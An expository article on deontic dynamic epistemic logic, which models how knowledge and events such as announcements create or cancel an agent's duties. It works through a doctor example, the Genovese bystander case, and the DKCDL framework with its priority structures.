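# Deontic dynamic epistemic logic: how actions and knowledge determine what agents ought to do

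## Knowledge, obligation and events as possible-world models

Deontic dynamic epistemic logic is a branch of philosophical logic that studies how an agent's duties depend on what the agent knows, and how those duties change when the agent learns something. "Deontic" refers to obligation and permission, "epistemic" to knowledge, and "dynamic" to events that change a situation. The field's best-known example comes from *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, 2006). Uma is a physician whose neighbour Sam is ill, but nobody has told her. Intuitively, she has no duty to treat him until his daughter Ann comes to the house and tells her he is ill. Uma then has a duty to treat Sam, or perhaps to call in an ambulance or a specialist.

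Ann's visit changes Uma's information, but not Sam's illness or the norms of medical ethics. A theory that computes duties from the facts and norms alone therefore gives the same verdict before and after the visit, and is wrong at one of those times. Information can also cancel a duty. In another case from Pacuit and colleagues, Uma is about to inject a patient with the drug that has the better track record, and she does not know that the patient is allergic to it. Once she learns of the allergy, she is no longer obliged to give that drug.

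So a formal account needs one language that can express what agents know, what they ought to do, and what holds after an action or a message. We should be able to write "after Ann tells Uma, Uma ought to treat Sam" as a single formula and then calculate whether it is true.

### Knowledge

The calculation starts from a Kripke model. This consists of a non-empty set W of possible worlds, a relation R_i on those worlds for each agent i, and a valuation V, which records the worlds where each basic proposition is true. A "world" is nothing grand here: it is one complete way things might stand with respect to the few facts at issue. The notation w R_i v means that at world w, agent i considers world v possible. Knowledge is then truth in everything the agent considers possible:

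K_i φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that w R_i v.

Let q stand for "Sam is ill", and consider two worlds, the actual world w, where q is true, and v, where q is false. Before the visit, Uma cannot tell the two apart, so in either world she considers both possible. K_Uma q is therefore false at w because q is false at v, and K_Uma ¬q is false at w because q is true at w. Ann can tell the worlds apart, so at w she considers only w possible, and K_Ann q is true. Knowledge operators can also be nested. For example, K_Ann ¬K_Uma q is true at w, which means Ann knows that Uma does not know that Sam is ill. Any duty Ann has to speak up will depend on facts like this.

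For knowledge proper, logicians usually require each R_i to be an equivalence relation (reflexive, symmetric and transitive). Such a relation cuts the set of worlds into separate groups, and the group that contains w is the agent's information cell at w. The resulting logic is S5. Its laws for K_i are:

- K_i(φ → ψ) → (K_i φ → K_i ψ): the agent draws every consequence of what she knows.
- K_i φ → φ: what she knows is true.
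- K_i φ → K_i K_i φ: she knows what she knows.
- ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ: she knows what she does not know.

These laws are strong idealisations, and a theory in which knowledge creates duties inherits them. If Uma knows Sam's symptoms, and knows that those symptoms mean appendicitis, then by the first law she knows that he has appendicitis, however many steps the reasoning takes. She could therefore acquire a duty from a conclusion that no real doctor would have reached. The last law is also odd, because in S5 Uma knows that she doesn't know whether Sam is ill even before Ann's visit, when she has presumably not thought about his health.

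S5 also rules out false beliefs. To allow them, logicians replace reflexivity with seriality, the requirement that an agent always considers at least one world possible. They keep transitivity and the Euclidean property (if an agent at w considers both u and v possible, then at u she considers v possible). This gives the logic KD45. The actual world may now lie outside the set of worlds the agent considers possible, so her beliefs can be false, but she never believes a contradiction. Authors often use one operator for both knowledge and belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) does, and the conditions on the relation determine which one it expresses.

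### Obligation

Standard deontic logic, the oldest possible-world treatment of obligation, has the same structure. It divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, and Oφ ("it ought to be that φ") is true when φ is true in all the ideal worlds. At least one world must be ideal, so Oφ and O¬φ cannot both be true.

Dividing worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones is not enough to represent the doctor's duty, even with knowledge left out. Let p stand for "Sam gets treatment" and q for "Sam is ill". In the ideal worlds Sam is not ill and nobody treats him, so Op is false. The formula O(q → p), "it ought to be that if Sam is ill, he gets treatment", doesn't express the conditional duty either. It is true, but only because q is false in every ideal world, and O(q → ¬p) is true for the same reason. The division contains no information about what to do in a world that is already non-ideal.

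Bengt Hansson's remedy, published in 1969, was to rank the worlds. Lewis (1974), in *Semantic Analyses for Dyadic Deontic Logic*, illustrates the idea with a robbery. It ought not to be that someone robs you, and so it ought not to be that someone robs you and someone else then helps you. But given the robbery, you ought to get help, because the best of the worlds that contain the robbery are worlds where help follows. Hansson's conditional obligation turns this into a definition:

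○(φ|ψ) is true if and only if φ is true in all the best worlds among those where ψ is true.

An unconditional obligation is the special case ○(φ|⊤), where ⊤ is true everywhere. In Sam's example, the worlds where he is well rank highest, followed by those where he is ill and treated, then those where he is ill and untreated. Under this ranking, ○(p|q) is true and ○(¬p|q) is false, as they should be. Spohn (1975) gave this semantics a complete and decidable axiom system in *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic*.

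Under Hansson's definition, a conditional duty does not become unconditional just because its condition is true. Logicians call the inference that fails here factual detachment. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, illustrates the failure with a scenario that goes back to Roderick Chisholm. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming; if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. In fact he does not go. Parent ranks four worlds. The best is the one where he goes and tells them, and the worst is the one where he tells them and stays at home. In between are the world where he goes without telling them and the world where he does neither. He tells them in the best world overall, so ○(tell|⊤) is true. He doesn't tell them in the best world where he stays at home, so ○(¬tell|stay) is true too. But ○(¬tell|⊤)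 does not follow, even though he does stay at home. Something besides the fact itself must make the duty unconditional, and the agent's knowledge of the fact is an obvious candidate.

"Best" can mean that no other world in the set is strictly better (maximal), or that the world is at least as good as every other one (optimal). Parent illustrates the difference with two worlds that the ranking leaves incomparable. Both are maximal but neither is optimal, so on the optimal reading the set of best worlds is empty and everything is vacuously obligatory. The two readings agree whenever the ranking compares every pair of worlds.

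Hansson's definition does not mention an agent or what she knows. The condition is a fact, and the ranking covers all the worlds. One way to bring in knowledge is to look for the best worlds only inside the agent's information cell, as *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, 2021) does.

### Events

The last thing to model is the change itself, Ann's visit. In 1989 Jan Plaza published a logic for one kind of event, the truthful public announcement, which deletes every world where the announcement is false. His logic does not cover private messages such as a whisper or a letter. Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki found the general method in 1998 and set it out at length in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (1999). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, their insight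 was that an event can have the same kind of model as a situation. Agents may be unsure which event is taking place, just as they may be unsure which world is actual.

An action model U has a finite set E of events and, for each agent, a relation on E that links each event to the events the agent considers possible when it occurs. It also assigns each event e a precondition pre(e), a formula that must be true for e to happen. Ann can truthfully report that Sam is ill only if he is, so the precondition of her report is q ("Sam is ill").

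The product update combines a Kripke model M with an action model U and yields a new Kripke model, M ⊗ U:

- Its worlds are all the pairs (v, f) where v is a world of M, f is an event of U, and pre(f) is true at v.
- At (v, f), agent i considers (v′, f′) possible exactly when i considers v′ possible at v and f′ possible at f.
- A basic proposition is true at (v, f) exactly when it was true at v.

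The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a two-world example that fits the doctor's case if the names are changed. The worlds are again w, where Sam is ill, and v, where he is not. The agents are now Uma and a nurse named Rebecca, and neither knows which world is actual.

Suppose Ann makes a public announcement by shouting in the street that her father, Sam, is ill. The action model has one event e with precondition q, and both agents consider only e possible when it occurs. The possible pairs are (w, e) and (v, e), but q is false at v, so the update removes (v, e). Only the world (w, e) remains, and there both agents know that Sam is ill. Each also knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

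Now suppose that Ann tells Uma in private and Rebecca notices nothing. Modelling this requires two events. Event e is the message and has precondition q. Event f, in which nothing happens, has precondition ⊤. When e occurs, Uma considers only e possible, while Rebecca considers only f possible. When f occurs, both consider only f possible. Event e can happen only at w, and f can happen at either world, so the new model has three worlds.

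| | Worlds | Worlds Uma considers possible | Worlds Rebecca considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | w (ill), v (not ill) | at w and at v: both | at w and at v: both |
| After the public announcement | (w, e) | at (w, e): only (w, e) | at (w, e): only (w, e) |
| After the private message | (w, e), (w, f), (v, f) | at (w, e): only (w, e); at (w, f) and (v, f): both (w, f) and (v, f) | at all three worlds: (w, f) and (v, f) |

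The actual world after the private message is (w, e). Uma considers only that world possible, so she knows that Sam is ill. Rebecca considers (w, f) and (v, f) possible. Sam is ill in one and well in the other, so her opinion about his health is unchanged. But Uma is ignorant in both, so Rebecca is mistakenly sure that Uma does not know. Rebecca's accessibility relation no longer links the actual world to itself, so the model, which began in S5, is now in KD45.

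Private messages also make models grow, because the new model must keep the old worlds to represent someone's outdated beliefs. Baltag and colleagues show this with three children, two of whom are dirty. Each child can see the others but not itself, and all three know that at least one of them is dirty. The initial model has seven worlds. When the two dirty children announce to everyone that they do not know their own state, two worlds are removed and five remain. If they tell only each other while the third child sleeps, the model has twelve worlds, made up of five new ones and the original seven, which represent what the sleeping child still believes. If the third child is only pretending to sleep and suspects that the others are whispering, while they believe she is asleep, the model has 24 worlds.

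False beliefs like this can cause a worse problem. Suppose that after the private message somebody announces publicly that Uma knows Sam is ill. That is true only at (w, e), so the announcement deletes the other two worlds, which were the only ones Rebecca considered possible. With no worlds left, she "believes" every formula, including contradictions. Baltag and colleagues meet the same anomaly when their sleeping child wakes up and hears the others announce that they know. This would be a serious problem for a logic of obligation. If an agent's duties are whatever holds in the best worlds she considers possible, an agent with no such worlds has a duty to do everything, and a rule that averages the value of those worlds would have to divide by zero.

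Systems that combine knowledge with obligation therefore tend to stay within S5. This works because if every relation in both the Kripke model and the action model is an equivalence relation, so is every relation in the product. But it also means that no event can go completely unsuspected. Keeping Rebecca in S5 requires making her unable to tell e from f. The product then has the same three worlds, but she considers all three possible, so she doesn't know whether Uma knows. For many purposes that is close enough to not noticing, although Rebecca now allows for a message that never crossed her mind in the original story.

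The events so far change only information, but treating Sam or flipping a light switch changes facts. Later work added postconditions to action models to represent such changes. A postcondition post(e)(p) is a formula whose truth value before the event becomes the truth value of p after it. In the light-switch example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix G*, q stands for "the light is on" and its postcondition is ¬q, so each flip reverses the truth value of q. Only the last clause of the product update changes, so that p is true at (v, f) exactly when post(f)(p) was true at v. Grossi and colleagues use postconditions. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, does not use them, so an action in his models can only select among worlds whose facts are already fixed.

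Norms can also change, for instance when agents accept a new law. In *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, van Benthem and Liu study such changes together with changes of information. Grossi and colleagues keep the norms fixed through every update, and Cignarale keeps the values he assigns to worlds fixed, so in their systems a new duty always comes from new information or new facts.

### What holds after an event

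The product update makes it possible to add an "after" operator to the language. The formula [U,e]φ means "after event e, φ". It is true at w if either pre(e) is false at w or φ is true at (w, e) in M ⊗ U. The formula ⟨U,e⟩φ means "event e can happen, and after it φ". It is true at w if pre(e) is true at w and φ is true at (w, e). Each operator can be defined from the other, since ⟨U,e⟩φ is equivalent to ¬[U,e]¬φ.

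[U,e]φ and ⟨U,e⟩φ differ in truth value only when the event cannot happen. With U as the public announcement that Sam is ill, both [U,e]K_Uma q and ⟨U,e⟩K_Uma q are true at w. At v Sam is well, so a truthful announcement of his illness is impossible. ⟨U,e⟩K_Uma q is therefore false at v, but [U,e]φ is true there for every φ, including K_Uma q. The difference matters when the formula after the operator states a duty, because "After e, Uma ought to treat Sam", written with square brackets, can be true merely because e is impossible. Cignarale bases his definition of what an agent ought to do on the angle-bracket form, which guarantees that the action can take place.

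Whatever follows the operator is evaluated in the new model, where a statement that was true when made may be false. Suppose someone tells Uma, "Sam is ill and you don't know it." The statement is true when spoken but becomes false once Uma hears it, because she then knows that Sam is ill. Logicians call such formulas Moore sentences. For the same reason, a duty that depends on someone's ignorance, such as Ann's duty to inform Uma, can disappear when it is carried out.

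Logics with operators for actions and duties existed well before anyone combined them with these models of knowledge. Meyer's 1988 system, which he revisits in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, adopted Alan Ross Anderson's idea of adding a constant V for "a violation has occurred". An action is forbidden, roughly, if doing it always leads to a state where V is true. Segerberg (2012), in *DΔL*, followed the logic of belief change and aimed to represent both "the agent is about to do α" and "it is obligatory for the agent to do α". But Cignarale remarks that knowledge plays no explicit part in dynamic deontic logics. They can represent Uma treating Sam and classify her failure to treat him as a violation, but without an operator like K_i they cannot distinguish the case where Uma has heard from Ann from the case where she has not.

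## Duties that exist only when the agent knows enough

Pacuit and colleagues capture the difference Ann's visit makes by modeling the duty as knowledge, so Uma ought to treat Sam when she knows that treating him is best. They represent information with sequences of events, a method from earlier work by Rohit Parikh and R. Ramanujam, rather than with action models.

### Global and local histories

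A global history lists every relevant event in order, one for each tick of a clock that all the agents can read. An agent's local history is the same sequence with a clock tick, written c, in place of each event she misses. In an example from Helen Kwong's 2010 slides on the paper by Pacuit and colleagues, the global history is wxyzx and the agent observes only w and y, so her local history is wcycc.

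An agent cannot tell two global histories apart at time t if her local history up to t is the same in both. Her information cell therefore contains every history that matches what she has seen, and her knowledge obeys the laws of S5. Agents also have perfect recall, because nothing is ever removed from a local history.

The protocol is the set of all histories that could happen. Agents can learn about events they did not see only because the protocol excludes some sequences of events. The doctor case has four events: Sam vomits (v), Ann tells Uma (m), Uma treats Sam or offers to (r), and the clock ticks (c). Each of the first three happens at most once, and m happens only after v. Uma observes m and r but not v.

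Suppose Sam vomits at the first tick and nothing happens at the second. The global history is vc, and Uma's local history is cc. She would have seen the same if Sam had stayed well (cc) or had fallen ill one tick later (cv), so she does not know whether he is ill. If Ann instead comes at the second tick, the global history is vm and Uma's local history is cm. Only vm matches it, because the protocol contains no history in which Ann reports an illness that has not occurred. Uma therefore knows that Sam has vomited, although she did not see it.

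### When an action is good

The model also assigns a number, its value, to every infinite history. All agents share these values. Pacuit and colleagues do not try to justify them, which they call a job for "an ethicist (or perhaps a court)". Only the order of the values affects the verdicts. The definition of a duty then goes as follows:

1. Take the events so far and all the infinite histories in the protocol that begin with them.
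2. Keep the ones with the highest value. These are the best continuations.
3. Action a is good, written G(a), if every best continuation contains a, either as the next event or, on a looser reading that the paper also allows, at some later point.
4. Agent i has a knowledge-based obligation to do a if a is an action that only i can perform and K_iG(a) is true.

G(a) does not depend on what anyone knows. If Sam is ill, treating him is good whether or not Uma has heard about it. Before Ann's visit, Uma does not know that treating him is good, so K_Uma G(a) is false.

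The agent need not know everything about her situation, because the best continuations are defined separately for each possible history. The paper illustrates this with exercise. It ranks being rich and exercising highest, followed by being rich and not exercising, being poor and exercising, and being poor and not exercising. A rich person who doesn't exercise is therefore better off than a poor person who does, but exercising is better than not exercising whether one is rich or poor. Someone who doesn't know whether she is rich or poor still knows that exercise is good, and so has a duty to exercise. Likewise, Uma needs to know that Sam is ill, but not where he went to school.

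The word "every" in step 3 makes the definition strict. In the original story, Uma could also meet her duty by calling an ambulance. If treating Sam and calling an ambulance are equally good, some best continuations contain only the treatment and others only the call. Neither action is then good, so under the definition Uma has no duty to do either. She may do either, since the paper defines an action as permitted if at least one best continuation contains it. She really ought to do one or the other, but the language cannot express that because G applies only to single, unstructured actions.

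### Before and after Ann's visit

The paper avoids this difficulty by giving Uma only one way to help. It assigns these values:

| | Uma treats Sam or offers to | Uma never does |
|---|---|---|
| Sam falls ill | 1 | 0 |
| Sam stays well | 1 | 2 |

The bottom-left value is lower than the one beside it because a doctor who offers to treat a healthy man embarrasses herself.

In the history vc, Sam is ill and Ann has not come. The best continuations have a value of 1, and Uma treats Sam in all of them, so G(r) is true. But Uma cannot rule out the history cc, where the best continuations have a value of 2. Sam stays well in those and Uma leaves him alone, so G(r) is false. Since G(r) is not true in every history Uma considers possible, K_Uma G(r) is false, and she has no duty to treat Sam even though treating him is best in vc.

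After Ann's message, Uma considers only the actual history, vm, possible. Its best continuations have a value of 1 and all contain r, so K_Uma G(r) is true and Uma has a duty to treat Sam. Pacuit and colleagues state that, in this model, Uma has this duty whenever she is able to treat Sam and knows that he is ill, but not when she lacks that knowledge.

The paper's proof gives a maximum of 1 for leaving Sam ill and 2 for treating him, but the paper's stated values yield 0 and 1, which are the figures in Kwong's slides. The slip is harmless because treatment is one point better either way.

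Timing is a more serious problem. Treating Sam ten ticks from now has the same value as treating him at the next tick, so some of the best continuations of vm begin with Uma doing nothing. If "performing r" means performing it at the next tick, G(r) is false and Uma has no duty even after Ann's visit. The example works only if r may come later, but then Uma can put off the treatment at every tick, and there is no moment at which she has broken her duty.

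The obvious repair is to make late treatment worth less than prompt treatment. The paper's general definition suggests this, since it requires two histories to have nearly equal values if they agree for long enough. The values in the doctor example break this requirement. A history in which Uma never treats Sam has a value of 0, but a history that agrees with it for a million ticks before she finally treats him has a value of 1.

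The result also depends on Ann's honesty. The protocol contains no history in which m occurs without v, and everybody knows this. Suppose we add a history cm, in which Ann comes to the door and lies. After her visit, Uma cannot tell vm from cm. In cm it is best to leave Sam alone, so K_Uma G(r) is false again. The possibility of a lie removes Uma's duty, however unlikely the lie is. The public announcement in the previous section was also guaranteed to be true, by its precondition. Real doctors act without such guarantees, so they would hardly ever have a duty if every duty required this kind of knowledge.

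### Why news cannot cancel an absolute duty

Pacuit and colleagues call a duty of the form K_iG(a) absolute, because no further information can remove it. At a moment t, the agent has this duty to do a exactly when a is good at every history up to t that matches what she has seen.

1. Suppose she learns something. Learning rules out histories and never brings any back, so her new set D is a part of C.
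2. Whether a is good at a given history depends on the protocol and the values, and not on what anyone knows. Every history in D therefore gets the same verdict as before.
3. The action was good at every history in C, so it is good at every history in D. She still has the duty.

The argument does not work in reverse. If action *a* is good at every history in C except one, the agent has no duty to do *a*, but news that rules out the exception creates that duty. Ann's message creates a duty in this way. Pacuit's *Knowledge in strategic situations* states that acquiring knowledge may create an obligation but cannot erase a persistent one.

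The proof applies to a fixed moment. As time passes, events change which continuations are still available, so Uma's duty can end because she has treated Sam or because he has died, but she cannot lose it by hearing a report. Whatever an agent knows is true, so K_iG(a) implies G(a). An absolute duty is therefore always a duty to do what is in fact best, and no true report could show otherwise.

The case of the allergic patient is consistent with the proof, although it seems to be a counterexample. At first, Uma seems to have a duty to give the usual drug, d. Once Rebecca, here a nurse who knows about the allergy, tells her about it, she ought to give the alternative, d′. Uma never had an absolute duty to give d, because she could not rule out an allergy, and d is not the better drug in the histories where the patient has one. The duty she seemed to have at first must therefore be of another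 kind.

The result depends on assessing each history separately. Grossi and colleagues instead rank all the worlds in the agent's information cell together, so news that deletes the best worlds can change what the agent ought to do. They can therefore represent cancelled duties without a second notion of obligation.

### Default duties

For the duty to give d, Pacuit and colleagues replace knowledge with what they call justified belief. They arrange the histories in nested sets, or spheres, which together cover the whole protocol. The innermost sphere contains the most plausible histories, and each larger sphere adds less plausible ones. B_iφ is true if φ is true in every history that matches what agent i has seen and lies in the smallest sphere containing any such history. The actual history may lie outside that sphere, so B_i obeys the laws of KD45 rather than S5.

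An agent i has a default obligation to do a if B_iG(a) is true, where a is again an action that only she can perform. Every absolute obligation is also a default obligation, because whatever is true in all the histories she considers possible is true in the most plausible of them.

In the allergy example, suppose d has a value of 10 if the patient has no allergy and 0 if the patient has one, while d′ has a value of 8 either way. (The numbers are illustrative; the paper uses only their order.) Histories without an allergy are in the innermost sphere, and histories with one are outside it.

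- Before Rebecca speaks, Uma considers both kinds possible. Giving d is good in the first kind only, so she has no absolute duty to give it. But her most plausible histories are all of the first kind, so she has a default duty to give d.
- Rebecca's news rules out every history without an allergy. The smallest sphere that still contains a possible history is now a larger one, and in all the histories left, d′ is best. The default duty to give d is gone, and Uma has a duty to give d′. This new duty is absolute as well, because no remaining history favours d.

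Spheres can also represent the possibility that Ann is lying. If the histories in which she lies are in an outer sphere, her visit gives Uma a default duty to treat Sam, which Uma loses if she later learns that Ann made the story up.

This approach ignores how much is at stake. Suppose that d kills allergic patients, so that its value for them is −1,000 instead of 0, and that d′ is almost as good as d for everyone else. Uma still has a default duty to inject d as long as the allergy is less plausible than its absence. The spheres rank histories by plausibility but do not assign them probabilities, so the definition cannot weigh a small chance of death against the benefit of a slightly better drug. Any rule that averages values over the worlds an agent considers possible, as Cignarale's does, will treat such a case differently.

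### The Genovese murder

Pacuit and colleagues apply default duties to the murder of Kitty Genovese, who was stabbed to death near her home in Queens, New York, early on 13 March 1964. In the version they quote, at least 38 people heard or saw part of the attack, and about 35 minutes passed before anyone called the police. One neighbour, Mr Koshkin, wanted to call, but his wife stopped him. She later told reporters she had told him that "there must have been 30 calls already".

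The paper explains the neighbours' inaction by the lack of an individual duty to call the police, not by indifference. All the neighbours knew that the good histories were those in which somebody called, but in some of those histories the caller was someone else. Each neighbour therefore had a best continuation that did not include his or her own call, so nobody had even a default duty to make one. The paper adds that the neighbours did have a duty as a group to do something. It compares a man alone on a beach who sees a boy drowning with the same man in a crowd of 50. He has a default duty to help when he is alone, but not in the crowd, which may include better swimmers or the boy's friends.

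The paper states the group's duty only in informal prose. In the formal model, at least one neighbour calls in every best continuation, but the formal language has no operator for a duty that several agents share. Uma's choice between treatment and an ambulance raises the same difficulty, except that here different people would carry out the alternatives.

It is also doubtful that the neighbours' information explains the result. If a call from any of them would do equally well, then "this neighbour calls" does not count as good for any of them, whatever they know. Telling them all that nobody has phoned yet would not change that. The paper's own contrasting example has the same problem. A child is crying in a waiting room while her mother is away, and everyone can see that nobody is comforting her. The paper grants that still no one has a default duty, but says that typically a woman in the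 room will notice and take responsibility. Its definitions do not explain why she should.

Mrs Koshkin thought that other people *had* called, whereas the formal analysis relies only on the fact that they *could* call. Her reason matters if a prompt call is worth more than a late one, and Kwong objects that, on that assumption, the model is not enough for the Genovese case. The model lets only one agent act at any moment. Under that assumption, if nobody has called, every best continuation starts with a call by the neighbour who can act now, so calling is good for that neighbour after all. Only a belief that someone has already called would free him from a default duty. Even then the problem of stakes returns, because an unnecessary call does almost no harm and someone may die if nobody calls.

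The facts of the case also differ from what the paper assumed. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, examined the trial transcripts and other legal documents. They found no evidence that 38 people watched or that the witnesses did nothing. Five residents of the surrounding apartments testified, including Samuel Koshkin. Three had seen Genovese and her attacker together, but none of the three reported seeing the stabbing. One had shouted at the man and scared him off, after which Genovese got up and walked out of sight. The second, fatal attack took place in a stairwell, where only one known witness could have seen it. Several residents have said that they or their relatives called the police, although most of these accounts date from decades later.

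The New York Times, which had made the story famous on its front page, later corrected it in its obituary of the murderer, which also ran in the Bend Bulletin as *His killing of Genovese shocked the nation* (2016). The obituary says that the number of witnesses was grossly exaggerated and that there were two attacks, not three. It acknowledges that some neighbours ignored cries for help. But many thought they were hearing drunks or lovers quarrelling, and two people called the police after the attack. Sophia Farrar, who lived across the hall, ran to Genovese and held her until the ambulance came, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The urban legend of Kitty Genovese and the 38 witnesses* (2020).

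On this evidence, many of the neighbours were in Uma's position before Ann's visit. What they had heard could have been a harmless quarrel, so they did not know that a call was needed. The basic definition covers them without referring to what other people might do. The Koshkins fit the paper's analysis best, and the rest of the story is better read as a hypothetical case, though the behaviour it describes does occur. Manning and colleagues stress that experiments have repeatedly found people less likely to help when others are present, but this finding does not settle whether each of them had a duty to help.

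### What the paper leaves undone

Pacuit and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly conceptual. They set aside a hospital's duty to keep itself informed about its patients, which their definitions do not cover. They also do not build complex actions out of simple ones, which would be needed to express a duty to do one thing or another.

The main technical gap is the lack of a complete axiom system, a set of axioms and rules from which every valid formula follows. The paper proposes to start from the work of Joseph Halpern, Ron van der Meyden and Moshe Vardi, who had already axiomatised knowledge and time for models of this kind. Axioms linking knowledge to good actions are still missing. The examples also assume that all the agents act on the shared values, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows everyone knows it, and so on. The paper calls this assumption common knowledge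 of ethicality and builds it into the choice of protocol, without stating it in the logic's language.

Stating this assumption seems to require an operator for common knowledge. But Halpern and Vardi showed in 1989 that if such an operator is added when agents have perfect recall and share a clock, as they do here, no axiom system whose proofs a computer could check captures all the valid formulas. Pacuit and colleagues therefore need a way to express the assumption without the operator, which they leave to later research.

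## Ranking worlds by norms and updating the ranking

Pacuit and colleagues take the values of histories as given, but Grossi and colleagues compute their ranking of worlds from an explicit list of norms. Their logic, DKCDL, adds events to KCDL, a static logic that one of them, Xingchi Su, published in 2020.

### The best worlds an agent considers possible

DKCDL starts from an epistemic betterness structure. This is a Kripke model whose accessibility relations are all equivalence relations, together with a betterness relation ≤ on its worlds, where s ≤ t means that t is at least as good as s. All agents share the betterness relation. Because it compares every pair of worlds, it makes no difference whether "best" means maximal or optimal.

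Write [s]_i for agent i's information cell at world s. To evaluate ⊙_i(φ|ψ) at s:

1. Take all the worlds in [s]_i.
2. Discard those where ψ is false.
3. Of the rest, keep the best.
4. ⊙_i(φ|ψ) is true if φ is true in every world that is left.

Hansson's conditional differs only in the first step, where it starts from all the worlds in the model. Grossi and colleagues read the formula as "if i knows that ψ, then φ ought to be the case". For an unconditional obligation, ψ is ⊤, so step 2 discards nothing.

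If the agent knows that ψ is false, no worlds remain after step 2, and ⊙_i(φ|ψ) is true for every φ. A doctor who knows that Sam is well therefore has every obligation conditional on Sam being ill, including contradictory ones. The formula is informative only if the agent considers ψ possible.

### Computing the ranking from norms

The ranking comes from a priority structure, a method that Grossi and colleagues take from *Priority Structures in Deontic Logic* (2014). In their scenarios, this is a short list of norms, strongest first, each a formula that logically implies the next. World t is at least as good as world s if every norm that is true at s is also true at t. When one norm is true at a world, all the norms after it are true there too, so we can rank worlds by counting the norms that are true at them.

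For the doctor's case, let q again stand for "Sam is ill" and p for "Sam gets treatment". The list has two norms. The first is ¬q, and the second is ¬q ∨ p, "Sam is well or he gets treatment". Four worlds cover the possibilities:

| World | Sam's situation | ¬q | ¬q ∨ p | Norms met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | ill, untreated | false | false | 0 |
| w2 | ill, treated | false | true | 1 |
| w3 | well, untreated | true | true | 2 |
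| w4 | well, treated | true | true | 2 |

Before Ann brings the news, Uma considers all four worlds possible. Sam gets treatment in only one of the two best worlds, w3 and w4, so ⊙_Uma(p|⊤) is false and Uma has no duty to treat him. But ⊙_Uma(p|q) is true, because w2 is the best of the worlds where he is ill.

Whoever writes the chain of implications must decide beforehand which norm gives way to which, so the logic applies that decision and does not itself settle conflicts between norms. If a list instead contained two independent norms, such as "the promise is kept" and "the injured get help", a world that met only the first and a world that met only the second would be incomparable, although a betterness structure has to compare every pair. The paper's definition of a priority structure does not rule this out, but the worked scenarios avoid it by using a single chain.

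### What an event does to the ranking

After an event, the product update generates the new worlds. DKCDL then discards the old ranking and computes a new one by checking the unchanged norms at each new world. In Cignarale's logic, by contrast, a new world (w, α) inherits the value of the old world w.

In the doctor's case, Ann's shout in the street is a public announcement of q, so it deletes w3 and w4. Of the two worlds left, w2 meets one norm and w1 meets none, so w2 is now the best world in Uma's cell. Sam gets treatment in w2, so ⊙_Uma(p|⊤) becomes true.

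The announcement changes no facts and the surviving worlds keep their old order, so this example doesn't require recomputing the ranking. The second scenario, which Grossi and colleagues adapt from John Horty, does. Somebody tosses a coin and covers it with a cup. Fumio and Chiyo ought to bet correctly, but neither has seen how the coin landed. Chiyo lifts the cup, looks, and by sleight of hand makes sure the coin shows heads. Fumio sees her look and thinks she may have turned the coin.

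The only norm is that the bet matches the side the coin shows. Each world specifies which side the coin shows and which side the bet will be on, so there are four worlds at the start. The bet matches the coin in two of them, one with heads and one with tails, so neither player has a duty to bet on heads or a duty to bet on tails.

The action model has three events. Chiyo can tell them apart and Fumio can't.

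| Event | Precondition | Coin afterwards | New worlds | Chiyo's duty there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She sees tails and leaves it | tails | tails | 2 | bet on tails |
| She sees heads and leaves it | heads | heads | 2 | bet on heads |
| She makes sure it shows heads | none | heads | 4 | bet on heads |

The third event actually happens. Chiyo's information cell then contains only the four worlds in the last row. The coin shows heads in all of them, and the norm is true in the two where the bet is on heads, so she ought to bet on heads. Fumio's cell contains all eight worlds. The bet is on heads in some of the best ones and on tails in others, so he has no duty to bet on heads. He also doesn't know that Chiyo ought to bet on heads, since he considers it possible that she saw tails and left the coin alone, in which case she ought to bet on tails. He does know that she has one of these two duties.

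If the worlds had kept their old ranks, Chiyo would have no duty to bet on heads. In one of the four worlds in her cell, the coin initially showed tails and the bet was on tails. That world was among the best at the time, but the same bet is wrong now that she has turned the coin. Worlds can safely keep their old ranks only if events don't change the facts that the norms mention, and Cignarale's actions don't change them.

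### The promise and the accident

In the third scenario, Driss has promised a friend to arrive at a party on time. On his way there he sees a car accident. Let k stand for "Driss keeps his promise", a for "there is an accident" and s for "Driss saves the people in it". The norms, strongest first, are:

1. ¬a ∧ k: there is no accident and he keeps his promise.
2. ¬a: there is no accident.
3. ¬a ∨ s: there is no accident, or he saves the people.

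Four accident-free worlds, one for each combination of k and s, are enough to follow the calculation. Before the accident, the best worlds are the two where Driss keeps his promise, so ⊙_Driss(k|⊤) is true. He saves people in only one of them, so ⊙_Driss(s|⊤) is false. The accident has the precondition ¬a and the postcondition that a becomes true. In the new model a is true everywhere, so the first two norms are false everywhere and the third depends only on s. The best worlds are now the two where Driss saves the people. He keeps his promise in only one of them, so he now has a duty to help and no longer has a duty to keep his promise.

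Grossi and colleagues use the case to show that even an unconditional obligation is defeasible. How it is defeated depends on the list of norms. Driss loses the duty to keep his promise even if he could call an ambulance and still be on time, because no norm on the list requires him to keep it once there has been an accident. If we inserted "there is no accident, or he saves the people and keeps his promise" between the second and third norms, Driss would have to do both, given the same four worlds. He would then lose the duty to keep his promise only if he considered it impossible to do both.

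The event changes only a, so s keeps the truth value it had before the accident, when there was nobody to save. The example works only if we read s in the accident-free worlds as something like "Driss would help".

### Norms that mention knowledge

The formulas in a priority structure may contain knowledge operators. In a small example from Grossi and colleagues, the stronger norm is r and the weaker one is r ∨ Kq, which is true if r is true or the agent knows that q. Among worlds where r is false, those where the agent knows q are then better than those where she doesn't. With such a norm, a world's rank depends on which other worlds agents can tell it apart from. A message that leaves every basic fact unchanged can therefore raise or lower a world's rank, which is another reason to recompute the ranking after each event.

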